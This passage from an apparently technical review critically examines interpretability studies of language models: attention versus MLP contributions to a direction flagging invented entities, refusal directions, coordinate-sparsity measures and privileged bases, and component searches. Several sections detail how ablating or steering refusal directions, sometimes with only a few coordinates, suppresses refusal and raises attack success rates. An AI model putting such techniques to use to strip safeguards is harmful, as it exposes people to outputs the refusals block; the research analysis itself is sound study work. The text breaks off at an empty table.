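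They built this direction from the matrix that converts the final residual stream into word scores, rather than from a difference of mean activations. They averaged the matrix's rows for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". At layer 25, the average projection onto this direction was 49.8 units higher for invented things than for real ones. MLP writes supplied 42.3 of these units (85%) and attention writes supplied 7.5 (15%).

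The split looks sound because the two parts add up to the whole gap, and because Galeone and colleagues recorded the stream before and after each sublayer, which captures Gemma's writes after the extra normalisation step. They report that the MLPs in layers 18 to 25 each added roughly 5 to 7 units, so nearly all of the MLP total came from the last third of the model. Attention slightly reduced the gap at layers 17 and 21.

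When Galeone and colleagues tried to use the signal from a single layer to control later attention, they found a gap of only about 0.01 at any one MLP output, which is hard to reconcile with the figures above. Twenty-six such gaps would add up to 0.26, not 42.3. The researchers may have recorded those outputs before normalisation or on a different scale, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

To control for the size of the signal, they measured the gap along 2,000 random directions, and the gap along the detection direction was 6.9 times the average of those. They don't report how much of the gap along the random directions came from attention and how much from the MLPs. If Gemma's MLPs write longer vectors in general, they might also contribute more than attention along many unrelated directions.

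The choice of direction matters even more. A linear probe separated invented from real things perfectly from layer 5 onwards, and the output of a single attention head at layer 9 also separated them perfectly. The model therefore represented the distinction long before the late MLPs wrote most of the gap. A mean-difference direction from the same model also separated the two groups almost perfectly, but its cosine similarity with the detection direction was only 0.11, so its split between attention and MLPs could be quite different. The 5.7 to 1 lead shows which sublayers wrote towards cautious openings and away from confident ones, but not which sublayers recognise an invented name.

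Galeone and colleagues also set the attention output to zero in selected layers and let the model answer.

| Layers without attention | Refused questions about invented things | Answered real questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% |
| 17 and 21 | 60% | 100% |
| 20 to 25 | 65% | 100% |
| 17 to 25 | 75% | 95% |
| 13 to 25 | 5% | 0% |

They conclude that attention isn't needed from layer 17 onwards and that removing it makes the model more honest. The first conclusion has some support, but the evidence for the second is weak. They don't state the sample size for this test, but the 60% baseline matches a set of 20 invented and 20 real things that they used elsewhere. If the test used 20 questions, the rise from 60% to 75% is three extra refusals. Even if those three were the only answers that changed, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25.

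The collapse in the last row is too large to be chance, but the model also stopped answering real questions, so the effect isn't specific to detecting invented things. Galeone and colleagues don't report removing MLPs, or removing attention only from layers 13 to 16. The result could reflect something essential in those four layers, or the damage from losing 13 attention blocks at once.

### Refusal: the largest shares and the totals

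For refusal, Siu and colleagues describe attention as the dominant signal separating harmful from harmless prompts. They calculated projection shares for the components their search selected in four models. In every model, an attention block had the largest single share, while the MLP shares were smaller and spread over more layers.

Attention leads here by the largest-component ratio, but it may not lead in total. The study charts each component's share but gives no totals for attention or the MLPs. The search selected more MLPs than attention blocks in every model, so the MLPs could match attention's total with a lower average share. The last column below, calculated from the published lists of components, gives the point at which the two totals would be equal.

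| Model | Attention blocks selected | MLPs selected | Average MLP share needed, as a percentage of the average attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 of 19 | 7 of 19 | 57% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 22% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 25% |

In Phi-4-mini, for example, two attention shares of 0.15 and nine MLP shares of 0.033 would give each kind a total of 0.3. Attention would lead by 4.5 to 1 on the largest component and not at all on the total. (These shares are invented, but they reconstruct 60% of the direction, which is within the range that Siu and colleagues report.)

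The selected components reconstruct only 50–63% of the direction, which leaves more than a third of it unaccounted for. Most of the omitted sublayers are attention blocks, including 15 of the 24 in Mistral Small 3.2, and their small shares could shift the totals back towards attention. Settling this would require publishing the shares of all the upstream sublayers (26 to 38, depending on the model).

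Siu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each selected component's output and the refusal direction, separately for harmful and harmless prompts. The MLP outputs generally pointed towards refusal on both kinds of prompt. The outputs of several attention blocks pointed towards refusal on harmful prompts, but their similarity to the refusal direction was zero or negative on harmless ones. The researchers suggest that MLPs supply a constant refusal signal, which attention adjusts according to the prompt's content.

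Whether attention or the MLPs dominate can depend partly on what is measured. Suppose that, along the refusal direction, attention writes 3 units on harmful prompts and none on harmless ones, while the MLPs write 5 units and 4 units. Attention then contributes more to the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts, by 3 units to 1, but the MLPs contribute more on harmful prompts alone, by 5 to 3. Cosines leave out length, so an MLP whose output has the same cosine with the refusal direction on both kinds of prompt could still write more along it on harmful ones.

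Siu and colleagues also point to an early attention block in Qwen3-4B and another in Mistral Small 3.2 whose shares exceed those of many later components. They take this to suggest that later components largely preserve what each block wrote. But a block's share is calculated only from its own write, so it would be just as large if a later sublayer had cancelled that write. The cancellation would appear as a negative share for another component, and Qwen3-4B has two MLPs with negative shares.

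The two studies used different methods, so together they don't show that MLPs handle knowledge while attention handles refusal. The choice of model can't explain the contrast, because Gemma 2 2B appears in both. But Galeone and colleagues used summed projections, a direction built from output words and a measurement near the end of the network, while Siu and colleagues compared individual shares of a mean-difference direction at the input of layer 13. Any of these differences could change whether attention or the MLPs dominate.

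### Transport and computation

Attention's contribution at the last token includes whatever it copies from earlier tokens. If an MLP at the word "explosives" detects that a request is dangerous and a later attention head copies that result to the last token, attention accounts for the entire contribution there, even though it only moved the result.

The reverse happens when attention moves the content of the request to the last token in a form orthogonal to the refusal direction, and an MLP there converts it into a component along that direction. The MLPs then get the entire share of the contribution, although they depended on attention for their input. The late MLP outputs in the Norlandia experiment could be an example, since the invented name comes earlier in the prompt than the token where Galeone and colleagues measured the gap.

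Looking at earlier positions can help tell these cases apart. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares two matched prompts and translates the difference between their activations into word scores at every token. If the distinction first appears at the words that differ, the model computed it there and attention then moved it to later tokens. If it first appears at a later token, attention moved the information needed to compute it, and the model computed the distinction there. The method also translates attention and MLP writes separately. Subtracting one run's write from the other's cancels what they share, which can reveal a readable distinction even where a single run's write translates into a jumble of words.

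An attention write is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, and the vector at each token is itself a sum of earlier writes. A researcher who holds the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values can therefore reassign part of attention's projection share to MLPs at earlier positions.

Crediting a head's output to the sublayers that wrote the vectors it copies accounts for the content of that output but not for the attention weights. Suppose a head copies the same 10-unit vector on every prompt, with an attention weight of 0.6 on harmful prompts and 0.1 on harmless ones. The 5-unit difference in its output comes entirely from the weights. Crediting that difference to whichever sublayer wrote the vector would miss the attention step that distinguished the prompts.

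Rana's experiment shows how many layers can pass before information moves to the position where the answer begins. Patching the residual stream at that position changed probabilities by less than 0.01 at every layer from 0 to 17. Rana explains that later layers could still read the prohibition from the tokens that contained it. Average attention weights on those tokens were nearly the same whether or not the model obeyed, even though the attention outputs at the last layer differed. The difference may come from the content that attention copied, or from a few heads whose weights differed too little to change the average much.

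### Direct and indirect contributions

A sublayer's write contributes to a direction directly, through its own projection, and indirectly, by changing what later sublayers write. Shares include only the direct part. Suppose an early attention block writes 1 unit along the direction, and a later MLP responds to that unit by writing 9 more. The shares are 0.1 and 0.9, so the MLP dominates. But removing the attention write eliminates all 10 units, while removing the MLP write eliminates 9. The two removal effects sum to 19, more than the 10 units written, because both include the 9 units that depend on both sublayers.

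The triggering write could even be at right angles to the direction, in which case its share would be zero even though the direction would disappear without it. This is one reason attention's 15% share in the Norlandia experiment doesn't show that attention matters little there. The collapse after removing attention from layers 13 to 25 is consistent with a large indirect role, but Galeone and colleagues measured the model's answers after the removal, not the detection gap. Measuring the gap again would show whether the MLPs had depended on attention to produce it.

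Csordás and colleagues tested indirect effects more systematically by skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B. In one version of the experiment, they skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen point and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed at the tokens after that point. Skipping layers in the first half of the model changed these outputs considerably. Skipping layers in the second half barely affected them, except for a few layers at the very top.

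These results suggest that most of the useful transfer of information between tokens happens in the first half of that model. They are compatible with Gemma 2 2B still working without attention from layer 17 of 26 onward. The tests differed, though, because Csordás and colleagues skipped whole layers in a much larger model and used maths problems.

A large direct contribution can also have little effect on the output. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer that correctly predicts "E" as the ending of "ACETYLCHOLINE". The model scores each possible next token by adding the contributions of three paths: one straight from the input, one through attention and one through the MLP. The highest-scoring token on each path was a different wrong one, and only "E" scored fairly high on all three, so identifying the dominant path would not explain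 the prediction.

In the same model, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection's effect on the predictions was about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective connections from "IN", because the other paths reliably lowered the score of "utions".

### What a ratio can establish

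If the split is complete and the parts add up to the measured direction, a ratio of summed projections shows which kind of sublayer wrote more of a particular difference along that direction, at one token position and up to a given layer. That can be enough to reject a claim. For example, if the measurements from Gemma 2 2B are right, attention did not directly write most of the gap along that detection direction, though it may have helped make the MLP writes possible.

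To let others check a claim that attention or the MLPs dominate, a researcher should report the signed total for each, with an uncertainty interval, and the ratio of the two totals. The researcher should also report the same split for random directions or shuffled labels.

Based on the totals, the gap should fall from 49.8 to 42.3 if a researcher removed everything attention wrote along the detection direction and held every other write at its recorded value. The researcher could test this prediction against an ordinary run, where the later sublayers would respond to the removal and the gap might fall by much more or much less. The difference between the predicted and actual falls measures attention's indirect contribution through those responses. In the example of the early attention block, the predicted fall from the shares is 1 unit and the actual fall is 10, so the indirect contribution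 is 9.

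## What does it show when a direction is sparse?

Researchers use the word "sparse" for directions in two unrelated senses. Component sparsity means that a few sublayers or heads account for an effect. Coordinate sparsity means that a few of the vector's entries account for most of its length or effect. If one attention head writes (3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5) and nothing else contributes, the direction comes from a single component, but its length is spread evenly over all four coordinates. If seven MLPs each write (1, 0, 0, 0), the direction is (7, 0, 0, 0), which has the same length. Seven components contributed equally to it, but it lies entirely in one coordinate.

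Siu and colleagues report both kinds of sparsity for refusal. In four models, 28–48% of the upstream components reproduced most of the effect of suppressing refusal, and about half of the coordinates within those components were enough. Whether half counts as sparse depends on how many coordinates an ordinary vector would need.

### Measuring coordinate sparsity

The table defines five common measures for a direction $r$ with $d$ entries and applies them to the invented vector (6, −3, 2, 0). None of them depends on the signs or order of the entries. $\lVert r\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values, and $\lvert r\rvert_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest absolute value.

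| Measure | Definition | Value for (6, −3, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% count | Fewest coordinates whose squares sum to at least 95% of $\lVert r\rVert^2$ | 3 |
| Hoyer measure | $\dfrac{\sqrt d-\lVert r\rVert_1/\lVert r\rVert}{\sqrt d-1}$ | 0.43 |
| Gini index | $1-2\sum_k \dfrac{\lvert r\rvert_{(k)}}{\lVert r\rVert_1}\cdot\dfrac{d-k+\frac12}{d}$ | 0.43 |
| Participation ratio | $\big(\sum_i r_i^2\big)^2 \big/ \sum_i r_i^4$ | 1.7 |
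| Kurtosis | $d$ divided by the participation ratio | 2.3 |

The squares are 36, 9, 4 and 0, which sum to 49. The two largest make up 92% of that, so reaching 95% takes three coordinates. The absolute values sum to 11 and the length is 7, which gives a Hoyer measure of (2 − 11/7)/(2 − 1) = 0.43. This measure runs from 0 when all entries have the same size to 1 when only one is non-zero. The Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, also starts at 0 and approaches 1 for a long vector with a single non-zero entry. The participation ratio estimates how many coordinates contribute substantially to the length. For four entries, it is 4 when all have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is usually computed after subtracting the mean, but this makes little difference for a direction whose entries average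 close to zero.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. Two of the criteria are especially relevant to language models. Multiplying a vector by a constant should not change its sparsity, because the units of the residual stream are arbitrary. Appending a copy of the vector to itself should not change its sparsity either, because otherwise the measure would depend on the width of the model. The Hoyer measure fails this second criterion. When (6, −3, 2, 0) becomes (6, −3, 2, 0, 6, −3, 2, 0), the Hoyer measure drops from 0.43 to 0.33, while the Gini index stays the same.

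All of these measures can change when the axes are rotated. For example, a rotation can turn (7, 0, 0, 0) into (3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5), which changes the Hoyer measure from 1 to 0 but keeps all lengths and angles the same. Coordinate sparsity describes how closely a vector lines up with a particular set of axes.

### The baseline for an unstructured vector

A direction with no special relation to the axes is still spread unevenly over them. Drawing each entry independently from a normal distribution produces such a direction. Some entries are large and many are close to zero, and squaring makes the small ones negligible. The baselines below are this report's own calculations from that distribution.

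The entries that exceed $t$ standard deviations in size make up a fraction $f$ of the coordinates and hold a share $q$ of the squared length:

$$f(t) = 2\big(1-\Phi(t)\big), \qquad q(t) = f(t) + 2t\,\varphi(t)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. Setting $q$ to 0.95 gives $t \approx 0.59$ and $f \approx 0.55$, so about 55% of the coordinates account for 95% of the squared length. The largest 10% account for about 44%.

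As the dimension $d$ grows, the Hoyer measure approaches $1-\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.20, and the Gini index approaches $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41. The kurtosis is 3, so the participation ratio is $d/3$.

A single extreme entry affects some measures much more than others. The next table compares a Gaussian vector with 2,304 coordinates, the width of Gemma 2 2B, to one in which a single coordinate accounts for a quarter of the squared length.

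| Measure | Gaussian vector | With one extreme coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates holding 95% of squared length | 55% | 51% |
| Share held by the largest 10% | 44% | 58% |
| Hoyer measure | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Gini index | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Participation ratio | 768 | 16 |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 146 |

The extreme entry barely changes the 95% count or the Gini index, but it lowers the participation ratio by a factor of almost 50. A researcher who reports only one of these measures could describe the same vector as ordinary or as extremely concentrated, depending on which one they choose.

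### Refusal directions against the baseline

Siu and colleagues sorted the coordinates of each refusal direction by size and kept the fewest that held 95% of the squared length. They kept roughly half of the coordinates, which they interpret as a sign that refusal is partly aligned with the coordinate axes. The table compares their figures with the Gaussian baseline. The 90% column is calculated here from the sizes of the sets they left out.

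| Direction | Coordinates holding 90% | Coordinates holding 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian vector | 44.5% | 55.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 43.4% | 54.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 43.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.8% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.1% | 50.9% |

A random direction would look almost as sparse. For vectors of these widths, the 95% figure has a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points from one random draw to the next, so chance could plausibly explain most of the one-point gap in Phi-4-mini and Mistral. The gaps in Qwen3-4B and Gemma are too large for that, but they are still small. (One appendix gives the threshold for Qwen3-4B as 97.5%, for which the baseline would be 64%. Two tables of results give 95%, and the step of 11 points between Qwen's two columns fits 95% much better.)

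The study also contains better evidence that the axes matter. The entries of each direction were roughly normally distributed with heavy tails, and each direction had between one and eight outliers, defined as entries more than 2.5 interquartile ranges beyond the middle half. A Gaussian vector of the same width would usually have none. The directions are therefore unusual in a handful of coordinates rather than in half of them.

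The steering results don't require any alignment either. For a mask $m$ that is 1 on the kept coordinates and 0 elsewhere, the main text gives the intervention on an activation $v$ as

$$v' = v - \frac{(m\odot v)\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

The mask limits which coordinates the intervention reads when it measures the projection. The vector it subtracts is still the full direction, so it changes every coordinate in which $r$ is non-zero. An appendix gives a different formula and describes it as the one used throughout the paper:

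$$v' = v - \frac{v\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,(m\odot r)$$

This version reads every coordinate but changes only the kept ones. If the first formula works, half of the coordinates are enough to measure how far an activation extends along the direction, whereas if the second works, changing half of them is enough to suppress refusal. The paper doesn't make clear which formula produced the main results.

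If $r = (6, -3, 2, 0)$ and we keep the first two coordinates, applying the first formula to an activation equal to $r$ leaves (0.49, −0.24, 0.16, 0), and applying the second leaves (0, 0, 2, 0). Both results have a projection of 0.57 onto the direction, down from 7. The kept coordinates hold 92% of the squared length of $r$, so both formulas remove 92% of the projection.

At the 95% threshold, masking the residual stream removes 95% of the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction, regardless of the formula or the choice of axes. Unsurprisingly, this suppressed refusal about as well as removing the whole gap. The masked versions reached 96.8–101.5% of the unmasked attack success rate. Siu and colleagues suggest that small coordinates may add noise, since attacks on some models succeeded slightly more often without them. However, an excess of 1.5% is about one more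 successful prompt in a hundred, which is within sampling error for a test of 512 prompts.

They also steered with only the small coordinates, which produced at most 15% of the full effect, even though there were about as many of them as in the successful mask. But these were exactly the coordinates that the mask had left out, so they held just 5–10% of the squared length. Using only these coordinates removes 5–10% of the average gap, and we would expect that to fail for any vector, sparse or not.

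### The rotation control

Siu and colleagues tested whether the model's own coordinate axes matter. They rotated each refusal direction at random without rotating the activations, kept the same number of its largest coordinates, and steered with the result. Over five rotations per model, the attack success rate averaged 0.6–11.2% of the unmasked baseline. They conclude that the sparsity depends on alignment with the model's own axes.

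But the rotation changed more than the alignment, because the rotated vector is no longer a refusal direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a randomly rotated vector is almost at right angles to the original, with a cosine similarity typically within about 0.02 of zero. Removing it should have little effect with or without a mask, just as random vectors had almost no effect in Raj's steering experiments. Siu and colleagues report no test of the rotated direction without a mask, so their control cannot separate the effect of masking from the effect of steering along an unrelated direction.

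A fairer control would rotate the direction at random, delete its small coordinates and rotate the result back to the original axes. This would still give a refusal direction, but the choice of coordinates would not depend on the model's own axes. Under the Gaussian baseline, the largest 50.9% of coordinates for Gemma 2 2B would hold about 93% of the squared length in a random system, compared with 95% in the native one. The cosine similarity with the original direction would be about 0.97 in both cases, so the masked direction should suppress refusal about as well on random axes. If it failed, that would be strong evidence that the native coordinates are special.

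Another experiment by Siu and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that components share a set of refusal coordinates. They averaged each selected component's output over harmful prompts and found its largest entries scattered among the coordinates that matter to the refusal direction, not concentrated in the most important ones. The positions of these entries also differed between components. They infer that sparsity emerges when the components' outputs are added together. Adding many unrelated vectors usually has the opposite effect, because sums of independent terms tend towards a normal distribution, which would fit a total that looks nearly Gaussian.

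### Deleting coordinates from a steering vector

More extreme deletions give better evidence, because they should fail under the Gaussian baseline. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) set coordinates of refusal vectors to zero in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They added each resulting vector to the residual stream to induce refusal of harmless requests, and subtracted it to suppress refusal of harmful ones. In Gemma and Llama, they tested two trained steering vectors as well as the mean-difference direction.

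They chose the coordinates to delete in four ways:

- at random;
- by size, starting with the smallest entries;
- by gradient, starting with the coordinates whose changes would least affect the model's choice between the steered and unsteered next word;
- by estimated effect, which multiplies each entry by its gradient.

On average across the vectors, most of the effect remained after deleting up to about 40% of the entries at random, or up to about 80% when the smallest were deleted first. With gradient-based methods, the limit was about 85% in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama.

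Cheng and colleagues interpret the tolerance for random deletion as a sign that the refusal signal is redundant across many dimensions. Geometry alone offers a simpler explanation. If the kept coordinates hold a share $q$ of the squared length, the shortened vector $u$ satisfies $u\cdot r = q\lVert r\rVert^2$ and $\lVert u\rVert = \sqrt q\,\lVert r\rVert$, so

$$\cos(u, r) = \sqrt q$$

Deleting 40% of the coordinates at random leaves about 60% of the squared length and a cosine of 0.77 with the original vector. Deleting the smallest 80% of a Gaussian vector's coordinates leaves 65% of the squared length and a cosine of 0.81. The limits of 40% and 80% are far apart, but both fall where the cosine drops below about 0.8.

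The results for the mean-difference direction in Gemma 2 2B show the same pattern in more detail. The attack success rates are from StrongReject, a benchmark that Cheng and colleagues had not used to choose coordinates. The cosines were calculated for this report, using the Gaussian baseline in place of the actual entries when the smallest are deleted.

| Coordinates deleted | Cosine with the original | Attack success rate |
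|---|---|---|
| Smallest 33% | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Smallest 53% | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Random 33% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Smallest 84% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Random 53% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Smallest 95% | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Random 84% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Random 95% | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The full vector gave a rate of 0.85, and the unsteered model gave 0.01. Apart from the last row, the rate never rises as the cosine falls, however the coordinates were chosen. For these two methods, the cosine with the original vector predicts the effect much better than the number of coordinates does.

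The cosine at which steering fails differs between models. In Llama 3.2 3B, randomly deleting 84% of the mean-difference direction leaves a cosine of about 0.41, but the rate was still 0.67. Deletion also weakens the vector, because the remainder extends only a fraction $q$ as far along the original direction. The full vector in Llama may have been several times as strong as needed to suppress refusal, so that a sixth of it was still enough.

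Geometry can't explain the results of gradient-based deletion in Gemma. Deleting 84% of a Gaussian vector's coordinates leaves a cosine of at most 0.76 with the original, and deleting 95% leaves at most 0.53. With gradient-based deletion, the attack success rates at those levels were 0.83 and 0.65, well above what the cosines would predict. The method kept coordinates to which later layers are unusually sensitive.

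In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B, gradient-based deletion left only 9 of the refusal vector's 3,072 coordinates. Subtracting this sparse vector gave an attack success rate of 0.83 on StrongReject, compared with 0.87 for the full vector. Keeping the nine largest coordinates instead gave only 0.11, so the nine left by gradient-based deletion matter because of how the rest of the model uses them, which can't be determined from their size in the refusal vector.

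However, the nine coordinates didn't reproduce the whole behaviour. Adding the full vector made the model refuse 97% of harmless requests, but with the nine-coordinate version it still answered 95.5% of them. The nine-coordinate version also did more general damage, raising perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, from 12.0 to 20.9, compared with 15.8 for the full vector. Suppressing refusal may require disturbing only a few sensitive coordinates, while inducing it seems to need much more of the original vector.

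Large entries account for some of the effect in Qwen3 8B. Keeping only the largest 0.1% of coordinates, about four, gave a rate of 0.44 on StrongReject, compared with 0.04 for the same number of randomly selected coordinates. The four largest entries of a Gaussian vector would probably be too small to produce this result. The large entries may reflect the massive activations described earlier, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test what they encode.

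They also report that the three kinds of steering vector kept many of the same coordinates after gradient-based deletion, far more than chance would predict, although the cosines between the full vectors were only 0.10–0.42. They take this as evidence of a shared low-dimensional subspace. But the method ranks coordinates by gradient, and the vectors are all applied at the same layer of the same model, so similar gradients would lead it to keep similar coordinates even for quite different vectors. The overlap shows that the steered models are sensitive to similar coordinates, but not that the vectors contain the same refusal signal.

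Another reason for caution is that Cheng and colleagues computed the gradients on one of the two sets of harmful requests and about half of the 200 harmless requests that they later used for testing. The StrongReject results avoid this problem, but they only cover suppressing refusal. For inducing refusal, the paper gives no separate results for the harmless requests that were not used to compute the gradients.

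### Does the residual stream have preferred axes?

In theory, individual coordinates of the residual stream shouldn't mean anything. Every sublayer reads from and writes to the stream through matrices that can mix all the coordinates, so rotating the stream and adjusting each matrix to compensate would give a model that computes the same function. Researchers say a space has a privileged basis when something about the model or its training nevertheless favours particular axes.

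Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, showed that trained models do favour some coordinates. They trained a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, and found that 20–60 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. They also calculated the kurtosis of each token's activation. If features point in random directions, the entries of their sum are normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations. The test can detect favoured axes but can't rule them out, because a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary.

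They then looked for the cause. LayerNorm treats coordinates individually, so they replaced it with a version that doesn't depend on the axes, but the extreme values remained. Limited numerical precision was another possible cause, since computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, but rotating the trained model hardly changed its predictions.

The most informative experiment inserted fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the sublayers during training. When all sublayers shared one rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the stream and appeared in the rotated coordinates where the sublayers computed. When every read and write had its own rotation, the extreme values almost vanished. Both models learned as well as the original. The preferred axes therefore arise when many layers compute in the same coordinates, and a model can perform well without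 them.

The remaining explanation was Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights. Adam scales each weight's update using the recent history of that weight's own gradient, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues called this conclusion provisional because they hadn't tested other training algorithms.

Later studies did, and they support it. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) modified Adam to calculate these histories in a randomly rotated coordinate system, which sharply reduced kurtosis and effectively eliminated the extreme activations. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also found that existing optimisers that work in rotated coordinates produce lower kurtosis than Adam. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, briefly reviews this evidence and adds that models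 trained with plain gradient descent have much lower kurtosis throughout training.

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains models less well after their weights are randomly rotated, and that performance drops further as the rotation mixes more of the network. The ordinary coordinates are therefore useful to Adam. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the earlier experiment, because Elhage and colleagues rotated the activations that pass between sublayers and let Adam update ordinary weight matrices.

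These studies concern extreme values in whole activations, which can cancel when one mean activation is subtracted from another. The refusal direction therefore may not lie along the residual stream's preferred axes. Those axes may also have no readable meaning. *From Attention to Activation* found that the same coordinates take extreme values whatever the input, and suggests that they represent no meaningful feature of the text.

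### Compression, localisation and interpretability

Coordinate sparsity has little practical value for compressing a steering vector, because the full vector is already small. Its 3,072 entries take up about 6 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, and adding them to the residual stream is a negligible part of the model's computation. A shorter list of coordinates would be more useful for building a monitor, but the nine coordinates in Llama 3.2 3B were chosen for steering. Steering along them suppresses refusal, but this doesn't show that reading them would reveal whether a prompt is harmful.

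Coordinate sparsity also doesn't locate a behaviour in particular attention or MLP blocks, because every block can write to every coordinate. Finding which blocks produced a direction requires a measure of component sparsity. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) provide one for single MLP units in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. They split the input to each unit into contributions from all earlier MLP units and attention outputs, then ranked these by how much each contribution varies between inputs. Keeping a small subset and replacing the rest with their averages usually preserved the unit's activation. The contributions depend on dot products between output vectors and input weights. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change these dot products, so this kind of sparsity can't come from the choice of axes.

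The contrast the deletion experiments found between large entries and sensitive ones also appears outside language models. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applied the Hoyer measure to the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier. At every layer examined, the channels' contributions to the output were sparser than their activations, and they became sparser with depth. Many channels were active on any given image, but fewer affected its classification. The sparsity of activations can therefore be a poor guide to how many parts of a network a behaviour depends on.

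Before interpreting individual coordinates, a researcher has to show that the native axes are better than random ones. One way is to repeat the whole analysis in many randomly rotated coordinate systems, rotating activations and direction together, and compare the results. If nine native coordinates suppress refusal but no nine coordinates in a rotated system do, even when the same gradient method selects them, the native coordinates are worth studying individually. The researcher would still need to find out what they respond to on ordinary text, since a coordinate that strongly affects refusal may affect many other behaviours.

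## Which components prove necessary or sufficient for refusal?

Norms, shares and sparsity measures describe what sublayers write while a model runs normally. To find out which sublayers refusal depends on, researchers have to change the output of some sublayers and check whether the model still refuses.

Attention heads that can induce refusal aren't always necessary for it. *Refusal mechanisms*, a study of Llama 2 7B Chat, used 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that differed only in the object the user wanted to make. The researchers measured refusal as the score for "Sorry" minus the score for "Sure" at the start of the answer. They then patched the outputs of six attention heads from a harmful request into a harmless one, at a single template token. The model hedged, and it refused outright when they doubled the patched outputs. But the model still refused a harmful request when they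 ablated the same six heads or replaced their outputs with those from a harmless request.

### Necessity, sufficiency and complements

A set of components is sufficient for a behaviour if it can produce the behaviour when the other components contribute nothing to it. The set is necessary if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove its contribution. The six heads in Llama 2 were sufficient for refusal, at least at double strength, but not necessary, so the model must have other ways to trigger refusal.

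A group of components can be necessary for refusal even if no single member is. If either of two heads can trigger refusal, removing only one doesn't stop it, but removing both does. Researchers therefore test sets as well as single components. A complement test applies the same intervention to every component outside the set, which helps show whether the set is special or many others would have worked as well.

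Siu and colleagues call a set of components sufficient if removing the refusal direction from its outputs is enough to suppress refusal. In this report's terms, such a set is jointly necessary for refusal. Only their complement test bears on whether the set is sufficient to produce refusal.

| Intervention | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction from the selected set only | Refusal disappears | The set is jointly necessary, because the other sublayers don't write enough to trigger refusal |
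| Remove the direction from all the other sublayers | Refusal remains | The set is sufficient, because it writes enough on its own |

### Writers and readers

A sublayer is a writer if it adds to the refusal direction, and a reader if its output changes in response to that direction. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short study of Gemma 2 2B, describes refusal in three stages. Early and middle layers determine whether to refuse, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers read it and produce the refusal text. A sublayer can be both a writer and a reader, and one that helps detect a harmful request may be neither if its output is orthogonal to the refusal direction.

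To find contributors of this last sort, the study measured how the projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15 responds to small changes at layer 5, described in terms of the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. The model normally answers a request to develop a strategy for hugging someone. The top feature for this request concerned sexual content, and adding it made the model refuse, saying it couldn't generate sexually explicit content. Adding the refusal direction also produced a refusal, but one that cited consent and cultural differences. The features at layer 5 therefore carry reasons for refusing that the direction alone does not. This evidence comes from three prompts, which the researchers wrote to be close to the border between refusal and compliance.

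### A search for the writers

Siu and colleagues searched for the writers in four models. The search had four steps:

1. Compute a mean-difference direction at the input of every layer, remove each one from the residual stream there, and keep the layer where this suppresses refusal most. This was layer 13 in Gemma 2 2B, 14 in Phi-4-mini, 17 in Mistral Small 3.2 and 19 in Qwen3-4B.
2. Leave the stream alone and instead remove the direction from the output of each upstream component, meaning the embedding and every attention and MLP block before the chosen layer.
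3. Drop components from this intervention one at a time. Each time, drop the one that makes the least difference to the average projection of harmful prompts onto the direction. Stop before the intervention's effect on the projection falls below 95% of its original value.
4. Keep dropping components, but now judge by behaviour. Each time, drop the one whose absence lowers the attack success rate (ASR) least on 463 validation prompts. Stop when any further removal would lower it by more than 0.05.

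Testing every set would have taken too long, since Gemma's 27 upstream components form about 134 million sets and each behavioural test took one to four minutes. The search needed only 354 to 446 tests per model. The projection in step 3 takes little compute to measure, and incoherent text can't inflate it, though such text can inflate the ASR.

The table gives the results on 512 separate test prompts. The third column compares the selected set with removing the direction once from the residual stream.

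| Model | Components selected | Effect retained | ASR for the complement |
|---|---|---|---|
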